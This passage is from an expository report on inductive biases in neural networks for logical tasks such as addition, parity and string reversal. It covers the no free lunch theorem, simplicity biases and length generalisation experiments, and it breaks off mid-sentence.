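# Inductive biases for logical and arithmetic tasks in neural networks, and whether architecture alone supplies them

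## What is a logical task, and when has a network learned one?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training uses examples to set the weights. A network trained on enough sums and their answers will usually answer some new sums correctly. How well it does on new sums depends on more than the examples, because many functions agree on any finite set of sums and disagree elsewhere. *Inductive bias* is anything other than the training data that leads a learner to one solution rather than another that fits the data equally well.

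Inductive biases, the preferences built into a learning system, matter a great deal on tasks that follow strict rules. Networks trained on addition or sorting often fit their examples almost perfectly and then fail on longer inputs, whereas a person who can add three-digit numbers can add thirty-digit ones with enough paper and time. Researchers disagree about which biases would let networks do the same, and about whether those biases have to come from a network's fixed wiring, its *architecture*, or can come from somewhere else.

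### Symbols, rules and an algorithm

Fujisawa and Kanai (2022) call problems of this sort *logical tasks* in *Logical Tasks for Measuring Extrapolation and Rule Comprehension*. The inputs and outputs of a logical task consist of finitely many kinds of discrete symbols. A finite set of rules, ideally without exceptions, relates the symbols, and an algorithm of several steps uses these rules to determine the output unambiguously from the input.

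A logical task does not depend on what its symbols look like. If someone shuffles the ten numerals, so that "7" stands for two and "3" for nine, addition is still the same task, although a learner can no longer use what it learned about numerals elsewhere. Fujisawa and Kanai's examples include arithmetic, sudoku, tables of invented binary operations, and SCAN, a dataset in which a model translates commands into sequences of actions. Image recognition does not fit the definition because its inputs are not symbols.

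Taken literally, the definition is very broad. As the paper acknowledges, it covers writing text, whose rules nobody could list in full, and problems that require an enormous search. The paper therefore narrows its target to tasks with a "white-box" algorithm, one short enough for a person to write down and carry out. This restriction is qualitative, but it excludes much of what the definition covers, and the two examples below satisfy it easily.

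### Two small tables

To add 478 and 356, one starts with the units column, where 8 and 6 make 14, so one writes 4 and carries 1. In the tens column, 7, 5 and the carried 1 make 13, so one writes 3 and carries 1. In the hundreds column, 4, 3 and the carried 1 make 8, so the answer is 834. The rule is the same in every column, where two digits and a carry of 0 or 1 determine the digit to write and the next carry. There are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible combinations, so a table of 200 entries, plus the instruction to move one column to the left, covers every sum of two whole numbers.

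Dawes, Segert and colleagues (2025), in *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition*, wrote the procedure out for any number base $b$. If $n_j$ and $m_j$ are the digits in column $j$, counted from the right, and $c_j$ is the carry into that column, then

$$s_j = n_j + m_j + c_j \pmod b, \qquad c_{j+1} = 1 \text{ if } n_j + m_j + c_j \ge b, \text{ otherwise } 0,$$

with $c_1 = 0$. Compare this with plain memorising. A list of all sums of two numbers below 1,000 has a million entries and contains no answer for 1,000 + 1.

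Parity needs an even smaller table. The task is to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or an odd number of 1s. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) treats it as a running state that each new bit updates, $g_t = g_{t-1} + x_t \pmod 2$, which comes to four entries:

| State so far | Next bit is 0 | Next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| even | even | odd |
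| odd | odd | even |

For the string 1011, the state starts at "even" and then runs odd, odd, even, odd. Keeping such a state correct through a sequence of updates is called *state tracking*. Addition also involves state tracking, since the carry is a state with two values, but a carry usually stops propagating after a column or two, so most digits of a sum depend only on nearby input digits. In parity, however, flipping any single bit reverses the answer, so a network that ignores even one position can do no better than guessing.

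### Three kinds of network, and how they train

A *feedforward network* passes its input through a fixed series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function, the activation function. The simplest version, the multilayer perceptron, connects every unit in one layer to every unit in the next. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes it as assuming nothing about the input's structure except its size. The tens and hundreds columns of a sum feed into different weights, so learning 7 + 5 in one column does not automatically carry over to the other.

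A *recurrent network* takes in one symbol at a time and carries a state forward. At each step it computes a new state from the old state and the next symbol, $s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$, using the same weights in $f$ each time. LSTMs and GRUs are recurrent networks with gates that control what the state keeps. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) illustrates that running a recurrent network for $t$ steps amounts to running a feedforward network that repeats the same weights $t$ times. Recurrent networks suit parity because $f$ only has to implement the four-entry table.

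A *transformer*, the architecture behind most current language models, processes all positions of its input in parallel. In each layer, a mechanism called attention gives every position a weighted mixture of information from the others. Attention alone does not account for order, so the designer adds a *positional encoding*, a signal that marks each symbol's place in the input. The number of layers is fixed, so a string of a thousand bits passes through as many layers as a string of ten.

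All three usually train by *gradient descent*. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on the training examples, and only on those examples. Calculus gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss. An optimiser, the rule for choosing the steps, then adjusts all the weights accordingly, many thousands of times.

### What counts as having learned the rule

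Prediction within the range of the training data is *interpolation*, and prediction outside it is *extrapolation*. The boundary is obvious in curve fitting. For sums, most researchers define it by the number of digits. A network *generalises in length* if it stays correct on inputs longer than any in training. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) uses a typical protocol, training models on binary sums of fewer than 20 digits and testing them on sums of 20 to 60 digits. An answer counts as correct only if the whole output is right, including the end marker.

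Exact-match scoring is harsh. If a network handles each column correctly 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, it will get about 94% of 60-digit sums right but fewer than 1% of 5,000-digit sums. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes statistical learning, which aims for a low average loss over some distribution of inputs, from exact learning, which requires a correct answer on every input. Exact learning is equivalent to doing well on every possible distribution. It is the natural standard for logical tasks, because a table with 199 correct entries out of 200 does not define addition.

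No test can cover infinitely many inputs, though, and there is no general way to calculate how long a test must be. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) studied small controllers that read, write and move on an unbounded grid. They proved that no algorithm, given the descriptions of any two such controllers, can compute a length up to which agreement guarantees agreement on all inputs. They also built a faulty binary adder that matches the correct one step for step on every sum in the training range, up to three digits, but stops too early on longer sums. The faulty adder needs 14 internal states, only three more than the correct one.

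They extracted a finite table of states and transitions from each of several trained networks and proved, rather than tested, that the extracted machine performs the task at every length. The guarantee extends to the network itself only under extra assumptions about its numerical stability, which they supported by experiment. Evidence this strong is rare. Most results in the field are scores on inputs somewhat longer than the training data. These scores are good evidence against a shortcut that fails within the tested lengths, but they provide no evidence about one that fails only on longer inputs.

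People also confuse what a network *can* compute with what it *will* learn. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) defines expressibility as the existence, within a class of functions, of one that is right on every input, whether or not anyone could find it from data. This report similarly uses *expressivity* to mean the range of functions a network could compute if someone set its weights by hand, and *learnability* to mean which of those functions training finds from a finite set of examples.

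A transformer may be able to compute parity and still fail to learn it from training. Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, proved that a transformer needs at least two layers to compute parity, and constructed a four-layer one that does so under fairly realistic assumptions. But in *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026), an ordinary sixteen-layer transformer trained on parity scored 49.41% on 256-bit strings, about the same as guessing. A variant with recurrence scored 100%, although the comparison rests on one random seed and 2,000 training steps. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reports that trained transformers stayed above 96% on longer strings when the task was a majority vote, but failed to generalise when it involved parity.

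### Where a bias can sit

Architecture is the most obvious source of inductive bias. A recurrent network uses the same weights at every time step, so whatever it learns about one column applies to the next. Much smaller design choices matter too. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, trained small transformers that differed only in the activation function. Those with GeLU did better on natural language and code, while those with ReLU did better on school mathematics.

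The format of the data can also supply an inductive bias. Dawes and colleagues gave a single-layer GRU its sums as a person would work them, one pair of digits at a time, starting from the units column. After training on three-digit sums in bases 3 to 5, the network was almost perfect on six digits and still accurate on ten. They credited the presentation as much as the recurrence, because a network given one whole number and then the other would also have to store and reorder the digits. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, found something similar in a pretrained transformer, Qwen3-0.6B, which they trained further on sums of up to 20 digits. On sums with 23 or 24 digits, it got none right with plain text, but 34.2% with position signals that marked which digits belong to the same column.

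The outcome also depends on supervision, meaning what the learner receives as the right answer. This can be only the final result or every intermediate step. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026), recurrent networks given intermediate steps needed fewer examples as sequences grew longer, but transformers got no such benefit.

The training objective and the optimiser also influence what a network learns. Many different settings of a network's weights can give a low loss, and *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) argues that the choice of optimiser affects which kind of solution training reaches, as well as how fast it gets there. The starting weights matter too. Bencomo and colleagues cite earlier work that used *meta-learning*, which trains on many related tasks to find good starting weights. The resulting network learned new linguistic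 rules from 100 examples, while the same architecture with random starting weights needed roughly 20,000.

These sources of bias are hard to tell apart in practice. For instance, the GRU's success at addition came from recurrence and a helpful format together, and the experiment does not show how much either would have achieved alone.

### The addition experiment of 2022

Fujisawa and Kanai tested three architectures on addition, with no special help. They drew 40,000 training pairs at random from the square in which both operands lie between 500 and 1500, about 4% of the pairs it contains. The test pairs came from a larger square, 0 to 2500, with the training square cut out. Each digit was a separate symbol, and only a complete correct answer counted. The networks were a multilayer perceptron, a transformer, and a *sequence-to-sequence* model, in which one recurrent network reads the sum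 and another writes the answer. The scores are averages over ten runs:

| Network | Weights | New sums inside the training square | Sums outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 1.3 million | 6.91% | 0.97% |
| Sequence-to-sequence | 3.3 million | 99.92% | 1.34% |
| Transformer | 3.2 million | 85.99% | 13.45% |

The sequence-to-sequence model in the middle row had mastered addition by the usual standard of machine learning, which is accuracy on new examples from the training range. Outside that range, it failed almost completely. The model was recurrent, so recurrence alone did not supply the missing bias.

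Number length doesn't explain the failure either, since no operand in the test had more than four digits. The transformer's correct answers all fell between 1000 and 3000, the same range as the answers in training. About half of the test sums have answers in that range, and it got only about one in four of those right. Most of its errors were in carrying, and the region where it succeeded varied with the random seed. Yet the training data did contain the rule, since each of the 200 entries of the addition table appears roughly two hundred times in the tens column alone. That is enough for a learner that uses one table for every column, but not for one that treats each column separately, because 2 + 2 never appears in the thousands column.

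These were small networks tested in 2022 with one plain number format. According to Papazov and colleagues, transformers with the best formats and encodings can do arithmetic at two to seven times the training length. Their own recurrent controllers, which learn from step-by-step traces of the procedure, generalized from three-digit operands to 5,000-digit ones. Without such help, networks still lose accuracy on longer numbers. Barman and colleagues trained Lucie-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, on sums of up to 30 digits. It scored 98.6% within that range, 13.6% one or two digits beyond it, and 2.29% three or four digits beyond it. Frontier language models of 2025 also lost accuracy as sums grew longer, according to *AI-rithmetic* (2026).

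### Four proposals and a warning

Fujisawa and Kanai concluded that logical tasks need new inductive biases, and they proposed four directions without testing any of them. One was to have the network find a finite set of fundamental operations, such as the single-column step in addition, and reuse them. Another was explicit stepwise processing, in which a network works through a problem in parts, spends more steps on harder inputs and perhaps writes out intermediate results as discrete symbols. They also suggested modules, separate parts of the network matched to the operations of the task. They cited evidence that networks do not reliably form reusable modules by themselves, so the modules would need their own bias.

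Fujisawa and Kanai's last proposal was to supply a description of the task alongside the examples. People rarely learn arithmetic from question-and-answer pairs without an explanation, and a description also covers inputs that any finite set of examples leaves out. In 2022 it was unclear how a network could use a description, but they suggested that pretrained language models might be able to. Barman and colleagues later tested a version of this by asking Llama-3.1-70B to judge whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. A prompt that spelled out the scanning procedure improved accuracy on short and moderate sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones, so at least for that model, having the rule in the prompt did not ensure that it was applied reliably.

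Fujisawa and Kanai warn that when a bias is very specific, the developer has solved the task in the system's place. For example, a programmer could wire the 200-entry table into a network and add a loop that moves from right to left. The network would add numbers of any length perfectly, but it would have learned nothing, and the wiring would be useless for parity. Sharing weights across columns is a milder intervention, because the network still has to learn the table from data. Fujisawa and Kanai don't offer a way to measure when a bias goes from helping with a task to solving it. They only advise developing biases using many logical tasks at once, so that a trick that works for addition alone is not mistaken for progress.

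## Why can no learner do without an inductive bias?

The networks of 2022 were trained many times on every entry of the addition table and still failed on most sums outside the training square. More examples from inside the square would not have ruled out the functions they learned, because an example constrains a function only at its own input. Philosophers knew a general form of this problem long before computers, and computer scientists later proved it as a theorem.

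### From Hume to the unbiased learner

In 1748 the philosopher David Hume asked what justifies the expectation that past patterns will continue. The sun has risen every day so far, but there is no contradiction in supposing that it will not rise tomorrow. Defending such expectations on the grounds that they have usually turned out right assumes that the past is a guide to the future, which is what needs to be justified.

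Mitchell (1980), in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, made a related argument about computer programs. Suppose a program learns to sort inputs into two classes and assumes nothing beyond its examples. It keeps every possible classification that agrees with the examples and labels each new input by a majority vote of these classifications. The classifications come in pairs that differ only on that input, so the vote is always a tie. The program can therefore only repeat the labels it has seen. To classify new inputs, it needs some basis for choosing between classifications other than agreement with the examples. Mitchell called this a bias, and the word still has that meaning in machine learning.

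### Three bits and six labels

There are eight strings of three bits, and 2⁸ = 256 ways to label them all with 0 or 1. Suppose a learner sees six of the strings. The labels 1 for 001, 010 and 100, and 0 for 000, 011 and 101, are what parity would give, with 1 standing for an odd number of 1s. The learner has not seen 110 or 111. Four of the 256 functions fit the six examples:

| Rule that fits the examples | Label of 110 | Label of 111 | Score of a learner that guesses 0, then 1 |
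|---|---|---|---|
| exactly one 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 2 |
| an odd number of 1s | 0 | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| (no short English name) | 1 | 0 | 0 of 2 |
| (no short English name) | 1 | 1 | 1 of 2 |

The learner in the last column averages one right answer out of two. A learner that guesses differently gets the same four scores in a different order, so its average is the same. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, work through the same case with bowls of oatmeal, which are hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not.

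A larger training set does not help. Labels for 1,000 of the 1,024 ten-bit strings still leave 2²⁴ possible functions, nearly 17 million, and for any missing string, half of these give one label and half give the other. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give the general count. With $n$ possible inputs, $k$ possible labels and $m$ labelled examples, $k^{n-m}$ functions fit the examples, and exactly $k^{n-m-1}$ of them give any particular label to any particular unseen input. So someone who starts out thinking all functions equally likely will still give each label of an unseen input probability $1/k$ after seeing the data.

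### Wolpert's theorem and its assumption

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved the result now known as the *no free lunch theorem*. He measured error only on inputs outside the training set, since a learner can get the others right by memorising them. In its simplest form, with two labels and no noise, the theorem states that for every learning algorithm $A$ and every training set $S$ that leaves out at least one input,

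$$\mathbb{E}_{f \sim U}\big[\text{error of } A \text{ outside } S\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Here $f$ is the true labelling and $U$ is the uniform distribution, which makes all possible labellings equally likely. Wolpert also stated the result as a comparison between any two algorithms. Loosely speaking, each has the lower error on as many targets as the other. This holds even when one algorithm uses *cross-validation*, the standard practice of choosing the method that does best on held-out examples, and the other uses "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the method that does worst.

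Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem depends heavily on the assumption of a uniform distribution over labelings. Sterkenburg and Grünwald recount an early criticism that this assumption makes every unseen label a coin flip, whatever the learner has seen. Learning is then impossible, so it is hardly surprising that all algorithms do equally badly. Wolpert answered that anyone who uses a particular algorithm has to show that the real distribution favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the burden lies with Wolpert, who gave no good reason for assuming a uniform distribution, or for thinking that the universe draws learning problems from any distribution at all.

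They are right about the burden, I think most readers would agree, but the need for a bias survives without the assumption.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald state a weaker version, in which every algorithm that works from data alone does badly on some target where another algorithm does well. To prove this, suppose a learner guesses 0 and 1 for the two missing strings. If the true labels are 1 and 0, it gets both wrong, while a learner that always guesses 1 and 0 gets both right.

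Ebtekar and colleagues use the same counting argument to show that a learner that begins with no bias cannot acquire one from experience. They treat each past problem as one example, and the whole function behind the next problem as the missing label. Past problems then leave every function equally possible for the next one. The paper illustrates this with evolution. In an unlimited population of creatures, each wired to compute a random function, a creature survives a day only if it answers that day's question correctly. After three days, the survivors all agree on those three questions but do no better than chance on a new one. Experience with other tasks can still give a network a useful bias for addition, but only if the network already had some bias when it learned those tasks.

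### Plus and quus

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) summarises an arithmetical version of the problem from the philosopher Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Suppose someone who has only added numbers below 57 calculates that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" this person has always meant *quus*, a function that equals the sum when both numbers are below 57 and equals 5 otherwise, so the right answer is 5. Every sum the person has done fits both functions. Larger sums would not settle the matter, because the sceptic can move the threshold beyond them. An explicit instruction would not settle it either, because the sceptic can reinterpret its words in the same way.

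In his puzzle about meaning, Kripke asks what fact about a person makes it true that they meant addition, and he assumes they perfectly remember everything they have done. He considers the simplicity of addition as an answer and rejects it. Simplicity may help someone choose between two hypotheses about a fact, but the sceptic denies that there is any such fact. A network's training data is a more favourable case, because somebody produced the answers by adding, so there is a fact about which function the network ought to learn. Simplicity can therefore still be a reason to choose plus.

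Functions like quus occur in practice. Examples include the faulty adder that Papazov and colleagues built and whatever function the 2022 transformer learned.

### The reply from compressibility

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, accept the no free lunch theorem but deny that it matters much for real problems. They argue that real data have far more structure than a uniform distribution would produce, and that neural networks are biased toward similar structure.

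One measure of structure is *Kolmogorov complexity*. The complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that outputs $x$. A million 1s have low complexity because a one-line program prints them. The parity labels of all 20-bit strings, about a million labels, also have low complexity. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have high complexity. There are fewer than $2^{m+1}$ programs of at most $m$ bits, and each outputs at most one string, so only a tiny share of long strings can have a short program. At most one $n$-bit string in about 500,000 has a program at least 20 bits shorter than itself.

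No algorithm can compute $K(x)$ in general, but the combined size of a compressed file and its decompression program is an upper limit on it. Goldblum and colleagues compressed a large collection of Amazon reviews to 393.2 megabytes. After they shuffled the data, the same method produced a file of 836.7 megabytes, so much of the saving came from the order of the text.

Their own no free lunch theorem replaces the count of functions with compression. Take $n$ inputs with random labels from $C$ classes. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier $p$ satisfies

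$$\mathrm{CE}(p) \ge \ln C - \frac{\ln 2}{n}\Big(K(p) + 2\log_2 K(p) + \log_2 \tfrac{1}{\delta} + c\Big),$$

where $c$ is a small constant and CE is the cross-entropy, a loss that equals $\ln C$ for a classifier that spreads its bets evenly. The idea of the proof is that a good classifier provides a way to compress the labels: one writes down the classifier and then only the information needed to correct its predictions. Random labels do not compress, so whatever a classifier saves on the labels it must cost in its own length. To halve the loss on a million random binary labels, it needs roughly half a million bits. For parity labels, a very short program brings the loss to zero.

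Unlike Wolpert's theorem, which is about labels a classifier has not seen, this theorem is about how well it fits the labels it is given. Goldblum and colleagues connect fit to prediction with a standard bound, under which a classifier that has a short description and fits the training data well will probably also do well on new inputs from the same source.

### Do networks favour simple sequences?

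One test of whether networks share the simplicity of real data uses a small language for number sequences. Its expressions combine the number 2 and the position $i$ by addition, multiplication and integer division. For example, $(2+i) \times i$ gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest code for an expression that produces it, which can be found by listing all small expressions. The test compared this complexity with the probabilities that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned to sequences cut to 30 digits. The probability fell exponentially as complexity rose. Davinci, the version with 175 billion weights, assigned more probability to simple sequences than the much smaller Ada.

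GPT-3 had trained on an enormous amount of text, so the result could reflect its data. Goldblum and colleagues therefore also tested GPT-2, an earlier model, with random weights and no training. They used sequences of two symbols and defined complexity as the length of the pattern that produces the sequence when repeated. Among sequences of ten symbols, the untrained models gave exponentially higher probability to the simpler ones. For longer sequences, they drew 100,000 samples of 100 symbols from each source:

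| Source of the sequences | Mean complexity |
|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 98.36 |
| GPT-2, untrained (three sizes) | 97.99 to 98.00 |
| GPT-2 Base, trained | 60.81 |
| GPT-2 Medium, trained | 48.41 |
| GPT-2 Large, trained | 46.34 |

With so many samples, chance cannot explain the gap between the random sequences and the untrained models, but the gap is less than half a percent. The mean understates the effect somewhat, because highly repetitive sequences are so rare that even a large increase in their frequency barely changes the mean. Still, most of the preference in the trained models came from training.

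Repetition is also a narrow kind of simplicity. Counting up from 0 in binary and recording 1 for each number with an odd number of 1s, and 0 for the rest, gives the sequence 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 and so on. A very short program can print this sequence, but it never settles into a repeating pattern. Logical tasks produce sequences of this kind, and the test with untrained models gives no reason to expect that the models favour them.

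### What the theorem leaves open

People cite the no free lunch theorem to support three different claims, but it establishes only that every learner needs some bias. The weaker version of the theorem is enough to show this.

One bias might still suit addition, parity and sorting, because the theorem excludes only a bias that suits every conceivable target, and these tasks are a tiny fraction of those targets. Goldblum and colleagues offer evidence that general biases can work well on many kinds of problem. They trained *convolutional networks*, which apply the same small filter all over an image, on tables of data such as flight delays and advertising clicks, arranged as if they were images. The networks predicted well, although the tables had no spatial structure for the filters to exploit. In another experiment, they combined a small image classifier with a large one and penalised reliance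 on the large one. The combination scored 93.86% on CIFAR-10, a small dataset, and 81.09% on the much larger ImageNet, matching the better of its two parts each time. On CIFAR-100 it reached only 71.99%, against 75.16% for the small classifier alone. None of these experiments tested a logical task outside its training range, so whether such tasks need a more specific bias is still an empirical question.

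The theorem does not require the bias to come from the architecture. It treats a learner as a function from training data to predictions. Architecture, starting weights, optimiser and the order in which the digits arrive all help to determine that function, and the proof does not distinguish between them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that the bias need not be a fixed part of the algorithm. Many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a set of candidate functions that the user picks for the problem.

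Goldblum and colleagues recommend soft preferences over hard constraints such as shared weights. They cite a finding that transformers can learn to respect a symmetry more closely than networks with the symmetry built in. But they also argue that architecture does more than the optimiser to make good solutions easy to find. Only experiments can settle these claims about how networks behave.

### Simple in which language?

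Simplicity seems like an ideal bias for logical tasks, because a task with a white-box algorithm has a short description by definition. For photographs or prose, we can only conjecture that one exists. But a description's length depends on the language it is written in, so a rule that is short in one language may be long in another.

The three-bit example shows this. Call the bits $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$. Suppose a rule must be written as an OR of ANDs, a list of alternatives that each require certain bits to be 1 or 0. "Exactly one 1" then takes three alternatives, one for each position of the 1. Parity takes the same three and a fourth for 111. Parity is the longest of the four rules that fit the examples in this language. Now suppose the basic operation is XOR, written ⊕, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Parity becomes $x_1 \oplus x_2 \oplus x_3$, the shortest of the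 four, while "exactly one 1" needs the extra term $x_1x_2x_3$. Two learners using these different languages could both choose the simplest rule that fits the six examples and disagree about 111.

In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) conclude that which individual models count as simple depends on the encoding, so the choice of language is part of the bias. They also know of no theorem that connects an individual model's simplicity to good predictions without a further assumption about the problem. The established theorems concern the size and flexibility of the whole set of models a learner can choose from. Ebtekar and colleagues add that any assignment of probabilities amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some code, so people can end up calling whatever they prefer "simple".

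The usual defence is that Kolmogorov complexities in two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates one into the other. That constant hardly matters for gigabytes of text, but it matters a great deal when choosing between two short rules. For example, the faulty adder of Papazov and colleagues is only slightly larger than the correct one, so a change of language could easily make it the smaller of the two.

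Which rule is shortest depends on the description language, and this matters most when a learner must handle longer inputs than it has seen. Suppose a learner has seen only three-digit sums. Both "repeat the column step until the digits run out" and "do the column step three times, then stop" fit what it has seen. In a language with loops, the general rule is at least as short, since it does not have to specify the number three. In a language without loops, each step has to be written out separately, so the three-step rule is just three copies of the step and the general rule has no finite description. A feedforward network with separate weights in each layer is close to a language without loops, so a preference for short descriptions would favour the rule that fails on four digits. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in transformers, which spend a bounded amount of computation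 on each input and so cannot implement many simple algorithms that would generalise well. Their bound on prediction errors does not cover four-digit sums, because it applies only to new inputs from the same source as the training data, which here produces only three-digit sums.

Ebtekar and colleagues propose measuring descriptions relative to the learner's *information vantage point*, meaning everything the learner already has access to, instead of seeking an absolute measure of simplicity. They prove that other predictors can substantially outperform an ideal predictor built this way only if their code already contains extra information about the data. No computer can run that ideal predictor, but the idea also applies to networks. For an untrained network, the vantage point might consist of basic computing operations, and for a pretrained one it can include everything stored in the weights.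 Both a bias towards simple rules and a training objective based on description length then depend on which operations the learner can express briefly. If the learner's set of candidate rules is restricted enough, short examples can determine the rule at every length, regardless of the language used to describe it.

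## What must a network ignore for a rule to hold at every length?

The information a network can use to decide on an answer affects which rules it can learn and which ones training must rule out. A symbol's position causes the most trouble. In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Shintani (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, in the form 49+07=056. (OOD stands for *out-of-distribution*, which describes test inputs of a kind not covered in training.) The model got 92.0% of these sums right. When Shintani added one more zero in front of each number, as in 049+007=0056, accuracy fell to 0.08%.

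The extra zeros do not change the arithmetic, and the training sums already use all 200 entries of the addition table, but the zeros shift the digits. This model had an *absolute* positional encoding, a separately learned vector for each place in the string. The units digit of the first number moves from the second place to the third, that of the second number moves from the fifth to the seventh, and the last three characters fall in places that no training string reached. With any longer input, a network that relies on absolute positions or on a running count likewise receives values that its training examples never covered.

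### Coordinates and coincidences

He and Wu (2027) turned this observation into a theorem in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*. They define a learner's *situation* as everything its next action depends on. A quantity in the situation is a *coordinate* if it keeps taking new values as inputs get longer, as positions, counts, elapsed times and distances do. A *coincidence* records only whether two things are the same, so it has the same two possible values at every length.

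Their main example is string reversal, which turns 011 into 110. One learner stores each symbol under its position, then looks up positions 3, 2 and 1. If it trained on strings of up to 40 symbols, it has never encountered the label "position 41". A second learner adds one to a counter for each incoming symbol and stores the symbol with the counter's value. To answer, it retrieves the symbol most recently stored with the counter's current value, lowers the counter by one, and repeats. After 011 the counter is at 3, so the learner retrieves 1 at 3, 1 at 2, and 0 at 1.

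The second learner's counter also reaches new values on long strings, but its decisions depend only on which stored reading matches the present one, not on the value itself. Its situation consists of the current symbol, the retrieved symbol and whether the input has ended. He and Wu count eight such situations for binary strings. All eight occur in strings of up to two symbols, and a string of 500 symbols adds no others.

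The first part of the theorem concerns learners that use a coordinate when they answer. Suppose such a learner is right on every training input, meaning every input up to length $N$. Some longer input gives the coordinate a value it never took in training. Changing the learner's answer only at that value produces a twin, analogous to quus, that matches the learner on every training input but differs on the longer one.

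The second part concerns learners whose situations contain only coincidences, the current symbol, and states and records from finite sets. A rule for such a learner is a table that gives an action for each situation, so with $|S|$ possible situations and $|A|$ possible actions there are at most $|A|^{|S|}$ rules. Each wrong rule has a shortest input on which it fails. Because there are finitely many rules, these inputs have a maximum length, $N_{\text{teach}}$. A learner in this class that is right on all inputs up to length $N_{\text{teach}}$ is therefore right on every input its memory can hold.

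$N_{\text{teach}}$ can be much longer than $N^*$, He and Wu's term for the length by which every situation in the correct procedure has come up. For their own hand-written procedures, $N^*$ is 2 for reversal, 9 for binary addition and 15 for arithmetic modulo 5. A learner that imitates every internal step of the procedure up to $N^*$ will follow it at all lengths. But training examples usually show only the answers, and a different procedure may give the same answers up to some length. He and Wu prove that this can happen when a controller has spare capacity. If the correct procedure needs $k$ internal states, a controller with $(m+2)k$ states can also build its own coordinate by counting the incoming symbols, behave correctly up to length $m$, and give wrong answers beyond it.

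The theorem is therefore weaker in practice than it may seem. The first part proves that a wrong twin exists, but not that training will find it. The second part proves that a sufficient training length exists, but gives no practical way to calculate it. Papazov and colleagues showed that no general method exists for the similar controllers they studied.

### A memory that the controller cannot see

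To test the idea, He and Wu built a memory by hand and trained only the controller that operates it, a GRU with 256 units. The memory has three counters, which they call clocks. Each clock has five rings with 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 positions, and one step advances all five. Since these numbers share no factors, their combined reading repeats only every 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 = 2,310 steps.

At each step, the controller moves each clock forward or back by up to two readings, or resets it to zero, and stores a record of that step. Thirty-six lookup heads then search the past records. Each head fetches the latest suitable record for which one clock's reading at the time equals the current reading of the same or another clock plus a small fixed offset. The controller receives the fetched records and a signal for whether each head found a match, but not the clock readings.

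He and Wu used fifteen tasks from a 2023 benchmark by Delétang and colleagues, with three runs per task. Training inputs had 1 to 40 symbols, and test inputs had 41 to 500. A run *fits* if it gets at least 99% of the output symbols right on held-out inputs of 31 to 40 symbols, and *extrapolates* if it averages at least 99% on the test lengths. Of the machine's 45 runs, 30 fit and 27 of those extrapolated. Of 45 LSTM runs, 19 fit and 12 of those extrapolated, all on tasks that need only a finite state. Of 90 transformer runs, half of them without positional encodings, 19 fit and none extrapolated. A transformer that reversed strings of 40 symbols without error had dropped to chance accuracy by length 50.

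The table gives average accuracy on the test lengths for some of the tasks. The last column shows the published results of the Tape-RNN, a recurrent network with a built-in tape. Those results are the best of 30 runs.

| Task | LSTM | Transformer (rotary positions) | He and Wu's machine | Tape-RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 100.0% | 49.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Reverse a string | 59.8% | 50.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
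| Write a string twice | 54.0% | 50.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Binary addition | 52.4% | 48.9% | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| Bracketed arithmetic modulo 5 | 37.3% | 19.9% | 27.0% | 95.4% |
| Sort five kinds of symbol | 90.6% | 28.1% | 58.9% | 70.7% |
| Binary multiplication | 51.4% | 49.8% | 53.9% | 58.5% |

The comparison was not quite even, because the machine had up to six training attempts per run and the other networks had three. The machine solves five tasks that no LSTM or transformer solves, but the Tape-RNN solves all five too, so the clocks are not the only memory that works. He and Wu do not claim otherwise. They prove that a tape and a clock are two descriptions of much the same thing, since a Turing machine's next step depends on the symbol under its head and never on where the head is.

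Better evidence for the theory comes from changing the clocks after training. He and Wu gave the reversal machines rings of 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23 positions, which repeat after 1,062,347 steps. Machines that had trained on at most five symbols then reversed a string of a million symbols without an error. With smaller rings, the machine should start confusing moments that lie a full cycle of $L$ readings apart. On random bits it would be right by luck half the time, which gives an accuracy at length $n > L$ of

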